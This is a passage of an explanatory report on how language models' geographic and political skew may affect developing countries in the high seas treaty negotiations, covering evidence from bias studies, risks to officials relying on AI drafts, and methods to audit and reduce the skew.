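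Developing countries often compensate for small delegations by negotiating in blocs. For example, Tessnow-von Wysocki and Vadrot quote a statement by Barbados on behalf of CARICOM, the Caribbean Community. Negotiating in blocs makes it harder to judge how well the documents represent each side. If the Group of 77, which has over 130 members, submits one proposal and ten developed countries submit one each, developing countries account for one document in eleven. That document represents most of the world's governments, but a search program that ranks passages by similarity gives it no extra weight.

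Joint statements can also hide differences within a bloc. Mukherjee and McCook report that members of the Group of 77 and China disagreed over several issues, including genetic resources and common heritage. A chatbot that searched only for "developing countries' position" could miss these disagreements.

Language may be less of a barrier in the negotiating room than in the written record. Ziegler and colleagues write that many developing countries' positions are poorly documented or not available in English. But Tessnow-von Wysocki and Vadrot observed that interpreters translated statements into all the UN languages as delegates spoke. English-speaking delegates could therefore follow a statement a Senegalese colleague made in French. The chatbot could use that statement only if someone wrote it down and the team added it to the database.

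Diplomatic courtesy can hide disagreement even when a statement is available. Ziegler and colleagues explain that delegates may describe a dispute as "robust exchanges" or "very rich discussions". A model that takes these phrases literally could mistake a dispute for a productive meeting. Polite language favours whoever is satisfied with the final agreement, because the agreed text remains clear while objections become vague. This does not automatically favour developed countries, whose delegates use the same language, but on benefit-sharing it would mostly disadvantage countries that wanted larger or more certain payments.

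The *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* should reduce this problem, since its reports often name the countries on each side of a dispute. The chatbot had access to these reports, so the polite wording of official documents is less likely to be the only reason for its answer about developing countries' perspective.

Nobody appears to have counted how much of the chatbot's database came from developed countries, developing countries, blocs or environmental groups. Such a count would be much easier than measuring a pretraining corpus, because the collection is small and many proposals name the delegation that submitted them. The one full prompt the team published contains proposals from the Philippines and an environmental coalition, so the search could at least retrieve text written by a developing country.

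### Later tests on ocean questions

Nobody seems to have repeated the study's questions on the leading models of late 2026. Researchers have built another chatbot for the treaty and tested models on maritime disputes, but none of this work measures whether answers favour developed or developing countries.

The other treaty chatbot comes from Ocean University of China. In *ChatBBNJ*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used one language model to write questions and answers about the treaty, its draft and the Law of the Sea Convention, and a second model to correct them. This produced 18,296 question-and-answer pairs. They used 77% of the pairs to train a small Chinese model, ChatGLM, and the rest to test it. The finished chatbot could also search the treaty and its draft.

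The specialised chatbot did better than the original ChatGLM and two other small models. When asked about area-based management tools, ChatGLM described a software application, while the new chatbot recognised the term from the treaty. Letting the chatbot search the treaty improved the results further. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the effect of adding documents across many questions, which Ziegler's team had not done.

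However, their scores measure how similar an answer is to the one a model wrote for the dataset. The scoring program compares the meanings of words in the two answers and calculates how much of each matches the other. An answer that calls payments "voluntary" could score almost as well as one that calls them "compulsory" if the rest of the wording was the same. The test can show that a chatbot has learned the treaty's vocabulary, but it would be a poor way to detect bias about benefit-sharing.

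*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers seven subjects on which the United States and China disagree, including the South China Sea. It asks models to agree or disagree with a statement and then with its reverse, so that the scores cancel out if a model agrees with both. Researchers could use the same method to test whether a treaty chatbot's answers consistently present benefit-sharing as a priority, by asking whether the treaty prioritises it and, separately, whether the treaty neglects it.

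On a scale from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States), the five American models averaged +0.14 on the South China Sea and the five Chinese models averaged −0.94. ByteDance's model gave a neutral answer or declined to take a side 78.9% of the time. Across all seven subjects, every model was more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points. Asking in Portuguese shifted answers in the same direction by only 0.12 points, so the effect was mostly specific to Mandarin.

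In these results, a model's answers about a maritime dispute vary with both the developer's country and the language of the question. But the test used only one statement and its reverse for each subject. It also provides little evidence about developed versus developing countries, because the Philippines, Vietnam and Malaysia all dispute China's claims, and UN economists class all four countries as developing. An answer that rejects China's position could reflect the views of China's neighbours as much as those of the United States.

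Retrieved documents can change a model's answer to a question about disputed territory. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) tested models on 251 disputed territories and found that they often gave different answers in different claimants' languages. A later study, *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), asked GPT-4o who owns the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea. Without documents, GPT-4o answered Vietnam in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, but China in Chinese. When it was given documents in English, its answers in Chinese changed to Vietnam, although most of the documents were neutral.

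A chatbot's answer can therefore change after it receives documents that do not support the new answer. This is another reason to be cautious about Ziegler and colleagues' explanation for the answers on benefit-sharing. The celebratory tone of UN documents may have influenced GPT-3.5, but only a comparison of its answers with and without those documents could show whether it did.

Most tests of models on fisheries have involved environmental or technical advice. For example, in *An Analysis of a ChatGPT Use Case*, Düzbastılar and Ceyhan (2026) asked ChatGPT 50 questions about planning artificial reefs. There appears to be no published test of whose position models take on mining the international seabed, even though the common heritage principle already applies there and countries disagree sharply about whether mining should begin.

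Organisations are still building ocean-policy tools with the same basic design as the high seas treaty chatbot. IPOS describes an assistant that searches chosen sources and helps its staff prepare policy options for individual countries. Its answers will depend partly on which sources the staff choose, as the chatbot's did.

Current models would probably avoid some of GPT-3.5's mistakes. They can process the whole treaty at once, so a search program no longer has to choose 2,250 words, and they are better at distinguishing a final text from a draft. Their training data can also include three years of commentary on the treaty, some of it critical. But their answers would still miss any objection that a delegate raised in a closed meeting and nobody wrote down.

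## What happens when officials rely on these answers?

Officials use language models to draft speeches, translate and do research. In 2026 South Africa withdrew a draft policy that cited sources that did not exist, most likely because someone had copied them from an AI tool. In experiments, people who used a biased writing assistant shifted their opinions in the direction of the bias, even when researchers warned them about it. Nobody appears to have measured whether these tools have changed a delegation's position at the UN or led a donor to cut training.

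### Who uses them

Ziegler and colleagues saw delegates at the UN use ChatGPT and report that some produced whole presentations with it. Their account shows that the practice existed by 2023, but they did not count these delegates, so it is unclear how common it was. They also did not say which countries the delegates came from or compare ChatGPT's drafts with what the delegates finally said.

The most detailed figures come from the United States. *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, published by TMF, the federal fund that put $18.2 million into the project, reports that the department's chat tool has reached 62,000 employees, with 98% adoption. Users reported saving two hours a week on average. At that rate, 62,000 people would save over six million hours a year, but the fund projects nearly two million for 2026, so many of them probably use the tool rarely. The fund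 has an interest in showing that its investment worked, and it gives no figures on how often the answers were right.

Other accounts show how diplomats use AI but don't count how many do. *Leading from the Edge* (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026) describes American diplomats using Google's NotebookLM to let new officers ask questions about procedures instead of searching manuals. *Beyond Borders* (2026), in the same journal, reports that Estonia's foreign ministry uses AI for real-time translation. A 2025 report from Harvard's Belfer Center also lists speeches and the analysis of Security Council videos as uses, and predicts that foreign services that lag behind will lose influence over the next five years.

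Use by UN staff could matter more than use by any one delegate. UN Today describes tools under development in the UN system that would combine governments' written submissions and summarise positions as delegates speak. If an official summary left out the African proposals on benefit-sharing, every delegation that relied on it would have the same gap in its briefing, whereas the same omission by a delegate's own chatbot would affect only one delegation.

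### What small delegations gain

Small delegations have a growing amount to read. According to UN Today, attendance at the UN's annual climate conference rose from 30,372 in 2015 to 54,148 in 2024, while the number of broad agenda items grew by 21% and the number of official documents by 27%. Ziegler and colleagues add that poorer governments often rotate officials between postings, so a delegate may join a negotiation with little background in the subject. Much of the work is also tedious. Officials write ceremonial paragraphs, summarise earlier texts and adopt the UN's formal tone, often in a foreign language.

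Models do this kind of writing well, and their mistakes in it are usually harmless. A delegate can quickly tell whether a paragraph thanking the chair is acceptable. Using a model to find a provision is also fairly safe if it names the article, because the official can then read it. The gains are less certain when checking an answer would take as long as doing the research, as with a summary of what 40 governments said.

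Wang and colleagues intended ChatBBNJ, the treaty chatbot from Ocean University of China, for representatives who had taken no part in the negotiations and for governments that have to pass laws to carry out the treaty. They report a precision of 0.919 and a recall of 0.901, but these scores measure similarity to model-written answers, not legal accuracy.

A precision of 0.919 therefore does not mean that 92% of the answers were correct. The original ChatGLM scored 0.822 on the same test, even though it wrongly described area-based management tools as software. Wang and colleagues do not report that lawyers graded the answers.

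One of ChatBBNJ's published answers, on the purpose of area-based management tools, contains a mistake that could matter in law. It mentions "particular conservation", whereas the treaty's definition refers to conservation and sustainable use. The answer also includes a garbled sentence about claims to sovereignty. Wang and colleagues correctly note that it covers most of the key points, and they acknowledge that the system's accuracy needs to improve.

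### From a wrong answer to a national law

If an official copied ChatBBNJ's definition into a bill, the law might cover areas closed for conservation but not areas where the government wants an activity to continue at a sustainable level. A government lawyer who compared the bill with the treaty would find the missing words within minutes, but a colleague who read only the bill probably wouldn't notice, because nothing in the definition looks wrong. The country's negotiating group would be unlikely to see the bill.

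The checks on a UN statement depend on whom the delegate speaks for. If a delegate drafts a statement for the Group of 77, other members will read it and probably object to anything that contradicts their agreed position. A delegate who speaks for only one country may not show the text to anyone, especially if the chair has just opened discussion of the subject and officials in the capital are asleep.

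An error can pass several official checks, as happened in South Africa. The country's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment, and the government published it on 10 April 2026. Journalists at News24 then found that some of the academic journals it cited did not exist, ITWeb (2026) reports. At least six of the 67 citations were fake, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a Stanford research centre. The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft and said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to AllAfrica's *South Africa* (2026).

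Wealthy governments make the same mistake. CISAC also describes a White House health report that cited nonexistent research, and a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency in which, by one count, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. But a small island state may have no newspaper with the staff to check a policy's references, so an error there could last longer.

Fake references are among the easiest errors to catch, since anyone can search for the title, but omissions are much harder. Suppose a colleague, a lawyer and a negotiating group all read a draft, and each misses 30% of factual errors. If they work independently, all three will miss about 3% of the errors (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If each misses 80% of omissions, all three will miss about half. These percentages are invented, but reviewers probably do miss omissions more often than factual errors. The checks would also be less independent if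 the reviewers asked the same model whether the draft was complete.

Once a government publishes a chatbot's mistake, other chatbots can repeat it. In an audit summarised in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, Mowafak Allaham put 712 real users' questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools. About 16% of the sources the tools cited appeared to be AI-generated. It is unclear from the summary how many of those sources were wrong, or whether any came from governments.

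### Can a writing assistant change the writer's mind?

The effect of biased assistants on their users is the best-measured part of this subject. In an early experiment, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI.

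Jakesch, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this with two more experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In one, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which they could accept by pressing a key. The researchers had told the model to favour testing. Another group read a list of the same arguments before writing.

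People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its view on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. That is about an eighth of the scale's full range, so it would rarely turn a firm opponent into a supporter. The assistant had a stronger effect than the list, which suggests that exposure to new arguments was not the whole cause. Even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions shifted, though this result is a little less certain because they chose to ignore the assistant and may have differed from the others to begin with.

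The other experiment avoided part of this problem by recording people's opinions weeks in advance. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used a biased assistant, this time based on GPT-4, moved toward its position, while those who wrote alone did not. Most people who saw the biased suggestions considered the assistant reasonable and balanced. Warning people beforehand or telling them afterwards made no difference. "Nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman told Scientific American for its article *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Official guidance that only tells staff to watch for bias may therefore do little.

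It is less clear how much this applies to diplomats. The researchers deliberately made their assistants one-sided, and an ordinary model's slant on benefit-sharing is probably weaker. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that any assistant has to choose which arguments and examples to offer, so even one without a deliberate slant can steer a writer. But participants in the experiments were giving their own opinions, whereas delegates usually follow instructions from their capital. The effect would matter most when those instructions are vague or the official who writes them also uses a model. The experiments also measured only short-term changes.

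Inexperience probably makes people more dependent on a model's advice. Ziegler and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who knew little about AI were seven times as likely to follow its recommendations. They also note that people rely on AI more when a task is unfamiliar, as it normally is for an official just reassigned from trade to ocean policy. The officials a model could help most may therefore also be the worst at noticing its errors.

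Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with diplomats. Researchers could ask officials to draft a statement on benefit-sharing, giving half of them an assistant that favours voluntary payments and half one that favours compulsory payments. Experienced negotiators could then compare the drafts without knowing which assistant each official had used.

### Cheap answers and funded training

The high seas treaty requires developed countries to help developing ones with training and marine technology. Ziegler and colleagues worry that chatbots could weaken this help, because officials in developing countries might ask a chatbot instead of seeking assistance, and developed countries might cut their programmes on the grounds that AI has made them unnecessary.

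This is plausible for some kinds of help. A chatbot can explain what an environmental impact assessment involves, which is part of what a legal workshop does. It can't supply a research ship or a gene-sequencing laboratory, and a government that offered a chatbot instead of these would struggle to defend the substitution.

There is no evidence yet that donors have replaced training with AI. This would be hard to detect, because governments cut aid for many other reasons. For example, staff at USAID, the American aid agency, planned to run a pilot project for a year from October 2024, but it ended after four months because the government dismantled the agency, according to the Foreign Service Journal. A fall in training budgets since then would not show that AI had replaced training. A budget document in which a donor gave AI as the reason for a cut would be better evidence.

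Officials' skills can also fade without any cut in aid. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) advise policymakers to stay able to do their work without a model. They warn that drafting and analytical skills may weaken and that a provider can change its terms without notice. This advice is sensible but harder to follow for a ministry with one ocean lawyer than for one with thirty.

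One reply to these worries is that small delegations gain more from the same tool, because large ones already have people to do the work. This is probably true of reading, since every delegation receives the same documents, whatever its size. If the documents take 200 hours to read and a model halves that, each member of a two-person delegation saves 50 hours, while each member of a twenty-person delegation saves five.

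Using models to write could instead put small delegations at a disadvantage. If a model doubles what each person can draft, a delegation that used to submit one proposal submits two, and one that used to submit ten submits twenty. The small delegation then has more to read, while its share of the proposals is unchanged. These figures are invented too, and no study has compared how much small and large delegations gain.

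Wealthy countries can also afford better tools. UN Today reports that delegations, especially those from developed countries, are equipping their negotiators with AI. The State Department built a secure version for sensitive material, but The Foreign Service Journal warns of diplomats using personal devices and consumer accounts when official tools fall short. A ministry with no official tool has only the consumer version, so its draft negotiating position may end up on a foreign company's servers. Ziegler and colleagues expect AI, like word processors and the internet, to change how officials work without upending the balance of power. Estonia's use of AI for translation suggests that a small foreign service can adopt these tools, but Estonia is wealthy and has unusually good digital services.

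### Dividing up the sea

Governments also use AI in marine spatial planning, which means deciding which parts of the sea to use for fishing, shipping, energy or conservation. Most of this AI analyses maps, seismic surveys and sensor readings, so the mix of text used to train language models has little effect on it. But it raises a similar problem, because some users of the sea produce far more data than others.

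Jao and Chuah, in *Artificial intelligence in negotiating energy production and other interests* (2026), note that shipping and offshore energy generate rich data, while small-scale fishing and cultural uses are poorly mapped. Suppose a program looks for a wind farm site with little traffic. In the north it finds 500 ship passages a month, because large ships broadcast their positions. In the south it finds none, although 60 small boats without transmitters fish there every day. The program recommends the south because its data omit these boats, and the fishers lose their grounds if officials follow the recommendation.

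Language models could add to this problem if planners use them to summarise studies or consultation responses. A port authority may submit a long technical report while a fishing village explains its objections at a meeting, which may leave the model with less text from the village. The IPOS assistant could have the same imbalance if its chosen sources contain little about small-scale fishing.

Jao and Chuah make a legal argument and do not measure how often skewed data has changed a plan. The imbalance they describe is between industries and local communities, and it can exist within a rich country as easily as a poor one. It may be worse in developing countries, where more people depend on small-scale fishing and where planning agencies have less money to collect their own data.

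Fishers who lost their grounds this way would struggle to overturn the decision. Jao and Chuah, using British law as their model, explain that a court would want proof that the bias affected the decision, not just that the data was skewed. The fishers could argue that the planners ignored something the law required them to consider, followed the program's output without using their own judgment, or failed to look into the facts. Each argument is hard to prove, particularly for people whose fishing never appeared in the data.

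## How can the skew be measured and reduced?

A ministry could use about 20 questions and a few hundred answers to measure how often a chatbot leaves out developing countries' positions. Finding out whether the training data causes the omissions is much harder, because it requires training models on different mixes of text. Naming a country in the prompt is the remedy that researchers have tested most. It usually brings answers closer to opinion in that country, but sometimes moves them further away.

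### An audit a ministry could run

Auditors should start with questions on which governments have openly disagreed, such as whether companies should have to pay for using marine genetic resources. They should choose the questions before seeing any answers, and report every result.

For each question, the auditors list what each group of states asked for, with a document to prove it. Recorded votes, written proposals and statements in the meeting room all qualify. The list should name the states or the bloc, since members of the Group of 77 often want different things. The auditors then put each question to the model in several ways:

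- with no perspective named
- with a request to include developing countries' objections
- with an added instruction of similar length that names no group
- in English and in another language
- with and without documents for the model to search

The instruction that names no group serves as a control, because any addition to a prompt can change the answer. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models requests unrelated to geography, with and without a note of the user's country. Llama 3.1 8B referred to the country in up to 31.7% of its answers with the note and 0.04% without it. A note that gave the location as "Unknown" still raised the rate of geographic references to as much as 2.9%.

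Auditors should translate the whole question, including any background, as Bladon and Bent did in their study of conflicts between countries. They found that a model from the French company Mistral was unfavourable to France when asked in English but mildly favourable when asked in French. The English result is uncertain because the model rarely gave either of the two permitted answers.

They also reversed each question, asking both which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably. A model that prefers one country should change its answer when the question is reversed. Of the 79 scenarios, 75 passed this check in at least 50% of the combinations of model and language, but only 31 passed in at least 70%. An audit that used only one wording could easily mistake a reaction to the wording for a preference.

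Researchers also need to repeat each prompt, starting a new conversation each time. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) found in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that models' stances varied more between repeated prompts than human survey results varied between samples of the same population. Chupilkin's study of UN votes has only one vote per resolution, so it can't show how often a model would have voted differently on a second attempt.

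Before the answers are scored, someone has to delete phrases that reveal the condition, such as "as you asked for objections", and translate everything into one language. Coders then score the answers without knowing which condition produced them. They separately record factual errors, listed positions that the answer omits, and whether the answer takes a side. Two coders should score each answer so that the auditors can report how often the two agree.

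Using a model to code the answers would be cheaper but riskier, because the model may favour answers like its own. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark 21 models' answers to questions about local culture, and Gemini 3.1 Pro itself ranked first. That ranking may be accurate, since each question had one correct answer to check against, but judging a stance leaves much more room for this kind of bias.

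The full design has 12 conditions, which combine three instructions and two languages, each with and without documents. With 20 questions and ten repeats, that makes 2,400 answers per model, or 120 hours for each coder at three minutes an answer. A ministry with less time could compare only the plain question with the one that asks for objections, which takes 400 answers and 20 hours.

Such an audit would probably be better at ranking models than at measuring how skewed any one of them is. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, found that the ranking of models stayed the same across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale.

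### How to read one result

Suppose that objections from developing countries appear in 30% of the default answers and in 55% of the answers to prompts that name their perspective. (These figures are invented.) The auditors asked 20 questions ten times in each condition, which gives 200 answers per condition. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the 25-point difference would be

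√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.048

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true difference would probably be between 16 and 34 points.

But ten answers to the same question are not independent. If a model never learned the objections to one article of the treaty, it will leave them out all ten times. The within-question correlation, *ρ*, measures this. It is 0 if a repeat is as informative as a new question and 1 if every repeat gives the same result. With *m* answers per question, the variance grows by a factor of

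1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

For ten answers and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The 200 answers then contain about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to 3–47 points. Naming a perspective probably still helps, but the effect could be very small or very large.

The table gives the interval for other designs with the same correlation. More questions help far more than more repeats.

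| Questions | Answers to each | Answers per condition | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 3 to 47 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 4 to 46 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 9 to 41 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 14 to 36 |

These intervals treat the questions in the two conditions as unrelated. Because the auditors ask the same questions in both, they could instead calculate the change for each question, which would probably give a narrower interval.

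The 25-point difference measures the effect of the prompt, not the skew. To measure the skew, the auditors need to count how often developed countries' positions appear in the same default answers. If those positions appeared in 80% of the answers and developing countries' objections appeared in 30%, the gap would be 50 points.

### Why an audit can't identify the cause

A model might leave out objections because its pretraining data contained few of them, because post-training rewarded short, diplomatic answers, or because the question seemed to be only about the treaty's text. Auditors can test the effect of the prompt by rewording the question, and the effect of retrieved documents by turning retrieval off. Neither test can separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, since auditors see only the combined result.

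Open corpora let researchers compare models' answers with training text, but the comparison shows only correlation. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) counted the names of ten large cities per region in a sample of an open corpus. The more often a region's cities appeared, the more closely models' results for that region followed a steady trend as the models grew (a rank correlation of 0.8). The paper concludes that imbalances in the data explain the differences between regions. However, regions whose cities appear more often also tend to be richer and may have better survey data, which could explain the differences instead.

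To prove that training data causes the skew in policy answers, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in their corpus. They could train one model on web text as collected and another on a version with a larger share of text from developing countries, keeping the length, languages and subjects the same, and then give both identical post-training.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used a design that can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. It took two models with different pretraining data, OLMo and T5, and trained each on both models' post-training data. It also repeated the training to see how much the results varied by chance. Pretraining had the larger influence, but the study measured reasoning errors, such as overvaluing outcomes that are certain, not views about countries.

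The same design would work for the treaty. Suppose a model mentions developing countries' objections in 30% of its answers. Rebalancing only the corpus raises this to 50%, and rebalancing only the post-training data raises it to 40%. Rebalancing the corpus would then appear to have twice the effect. But if training the same model again typically changed the result by 15 points, the 10-point gain from rebalancing the post-training data could be due to chance.

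The developers of the Olmo models publish the data from every stage of training, so a university could run this experiment on a small model. Results from small models may not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and only the companies that make those models could repeat the experiment at that scale.

### Prompts that name a country

Tao and colleagues placed models' and countries' answers on a map of cultural values and measured the distance between them. When they told GPT-4o to answer as someone from each country, the average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five models that anyone can download. They also used software to search for better instructions, then tested them on countries left out of the search.

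| Model | No country named | Country named | Best search method overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Naming the country helped every model on average, but it made the results for some countries much worse. GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, whose values it had matched almost exactly. In Tao and colleagues' tests, naming the country did not help for 19–29% of countries. GPT-4o's distance rose most for five wealthy places: Finland, Luxembourg, Andorra, Switzerland and Taiwan. The method may therefore work best for the countries whose values the default answers match least, many of which are poorer.

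Results were less consistent with a different survey. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, told eight models, including GPT-5, to answer as people from each of six countries. Seven models' answers moved closer to those countries' values overall, while Llama 3.1's moved further away for five of the six. Across all the models, the distance fell by 22% for India but rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When told to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to American values than to French ones.

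In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), prompts that named China or the United States reduced the distance by 18.7% when written in English but only 4.9% when written in Chinese. Officials who write in a language other than English may therefore gain less from naming their country.

A model whose answers match these surveys well may still be wrong about what Jordan wants from a treaty. Naming a country in the prompt can also add local colour to an answer without adding relevant information. When Col and Chan told a small model, Qwen3 8B, that the user was in Kiribati and asked for a metaphor about time, it wrote that time is "a tide in Kiribati". All five models added such references more often for countries in Oceania than for those in any other region.

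A delegate would probably get a better answer by asking the model what Pacific island states proposed on payments, and in which document, than by telling it to answer as a Pacific islander. This is free, but it only helps people who already suspect something is missing.

### Searching developing countries' own statements

Retrieval can supply positions that the model never learned, if the database contains them and the search finds them. Designers could reserve space in the prompt for each side so that near-identical treaty drafts don't crowd these positions out. If the prompt has room for 20 passages, they might set aside five each for the Group of 77, small island states, developed countries and the treaty itself.

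Someone would need to label each document with the state or bloc that wrote it. For a single negotiation, an official could do most of the labelling in a few weeks. But fixed quotas could give a minor objection as much space as a central one.

There is little direct evidence on how well retrieval reduces the skew in policy answers. Chen and colleagues gave models web search results along with questions about local culture. GPT-5.2 and one other model gained 4–5 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did not improve. Some of the relevant pages were poorly indexed, and models sometimes failed to use what the search had found. A database of treaty statements would avoid the indexing problem, but models could still fail to use the statements retrieved from it.

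Retrieval is at least affordable. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a common choice for governments that want to keep their own documents private while paying for a company's model. The paper's main example, a Singaporean agency that analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter, reports a large gain in speed but does not report whether retrieval made the model's answers less skewed towards developed countries.

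### Rebalancing the corpus and collecting new text

Developers can rebalance a corpus by repeating text from under-represented countries, which adds no new arguments, or by discarding text from over-represented ones. The gaps are often too large for either method to work well. In the web documents that Al Ghussin and colleagues labelled by region, the United Kingdom has about 190 times as many English documents per person as Middle Africa. Equalising them would mean repeating every Middle African document about 190 times or discarding more than 99% of the British ones.

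The labels are also a poor basis for rebalancing viewpoints. Most of the documents have no region label, and the subject labels describe cultural categories, not policy positions. For example, one group of American documents about politics is labeled "demographics".

Smaller changes are more realistic, though they can make a model slightly less accurate about other countries, as Zhou and colleagues found with BERT.

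Collecting new text would avoid the problem of repetition. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites a review of more than 1,800 datasets in which African and South American creators accounted for less than 0.2%. On 21 September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition to improve AI in underrepresented languages. It has 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, and aims to reach more than 3 billion people over five years, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). A secretariat will track what each partner has promised, but the partners had not yet decided how to govern the coalition.

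Google is paying for more than 150,000 hours of recorded speech from every district of India. Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform, lets communities set the terms on which others use their data. Some governments are collecting language data themselves. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reports that Togo has asked its citizens for texts, recordings and translations.

These projects will probably reduce factual errors and mistranslations. The Gates Foundation gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her water has broken, which a model could mistranslate as "thrown away water". Text in other languages also contains facts that English text lacks. Chen and colleagues searched for direct English evidence for the answers to 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43.

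Adding more languages to the training data may not add more viewpoints. A Swahili translation of a World Bank report repeats the Bank's position, and a recording of someone describing a market contains no position on fisheries. Many African governments publish their negotiating positions in English or French. Even text originally written in a local language may not change a model's answers much. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) cites a test in which 16 models, some of them trained only on Arabic, tended to choose Western names and products in passages about Arab life.

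Rystrøm and colleagues tested whether models that are better at a language also come closer to the values of its speakers. They compared models' answers in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese with national surveys. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills were also closer to local values, but OpenAI's models showed no such improvement outside English.

Parliamentary debates, local newspapers and statements from negotiations, in any language, would be more useful for policy answers than general speech recordings. The coalition's announced aims concern health, education and farming more than diplomacy, so it may collect little of this material.

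### Regional and national models

Lu and colleagues list government-backed models such as Singapore's SEA-LION, for Southeast Asian languages, and the United Arab Emirates' Falcon. Some of these researchers helped build SEA-LION or the Swiss model Apertus. The team describes training a model from scratch as the most expensive option and adapting an open one as much cheaper. But a government that adapts an open model usually can't inspect the model's original training data.

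In the best test of whether regional models reflect local views, Indian models were no closer to Indian opinion than global ones. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models of each kind, partly on 94 survey questions that Indians and Americans answer differently. An average American's answers would have been closer to Indian opinion than those of any Indian model. In some cases, regional training made a model match Indian culture less well than the global model it came from.

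Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of Indian text, especially for pretraining. *Computational Orientalism* (2026) goes further, arguing that a developer's location matters only if its training data contains little Western text. That seems too strong, since Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 came to favour China during post-training even though its training data contains a fair amount of Western text. A developer can evidently change how a model judges the developer's home country without giving the model the values of the people who live there.

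A small comparison by Chen and colleagues is more encouraging. A small model trained with a focus on French correctly answered 11 of 84 questions about French-speaking culture (13.1%), compared with three (3.6%) for a general model of the same size. However, the test measured knowledge, not opinions, and French text is far easier to find than text from most developing countries.

Building a model would make little sense for Kiribati, because it has about 130,000 people and the open web contains very little text in its language. Pacific governments could jointly maintain a database of their own statements for a small fraction of the cost.

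### Changing post-training and disclosing origins

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, so it is easier to change. Ceron and colleagues list 22.4 terabytes of pretraining data for OLMo 2, an earlier open model, and 1.41 gigabytes of sample questions and answers for post-training, about 16,000 times less. Developers could add example summaries that name each group of states and what it wanted. They could also recruit more people from developing countries to rate answers.

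So far, developers have not generally used post-training to make models more even-handed. In six of the seven model families that Bladon and Bent tested, preferences varied more between countries after post-training than before. When Col and Chan retrained two small models to stop them from inserting the user's location, one hardly changed and the other inserted it more often. No one has published a test of whether post-training can make a model include more sides of a negotiation.

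Developers could disclose how much of their training data comes from each country, which the summaries required by EU law do not show. This would take little work for text from the web, since developers generally know each page's address. Disclosure would not change any answer by itself, but even rough counts by publisher's country would let researchers check whether models trained on more text from developing countries leave out fewer of those countries' positions.

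### What would a fair mix be?

Anyone correcting a skew has to decide what the right shares are, and critics can reasonably object that no mix is neutral. Different rules produce very different shares. If a model writes 1,000 words on what governments want and divides the space by population, India gets about 180 words, the United States about 40, and all the small island developing states together about eight. If every state gets the same space, India gets five words and the island states together get about 200.

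Weighting by population gives each person equal weight, but it leaves small island states almost no space and assumes that governments speak for their people. Weighting by state suits treaty negotiations, where each government decides whether to join, but it ignores how many people each government represents.

Another option is to weight positions by the strength of the arguments for them. An argument would then count once, whether one ministry or forty had published it, which removes the advantage of producing more text. This works fairly well for factual disputes, such as whether compulsory payments would discourage research, but badly for disputes about principles. Evidence can't settle whether genetic resources from the high seas belong to everyone or to whoever collects them, and a model trained on a lopsided corpus would be poor at judging which case is stronger.

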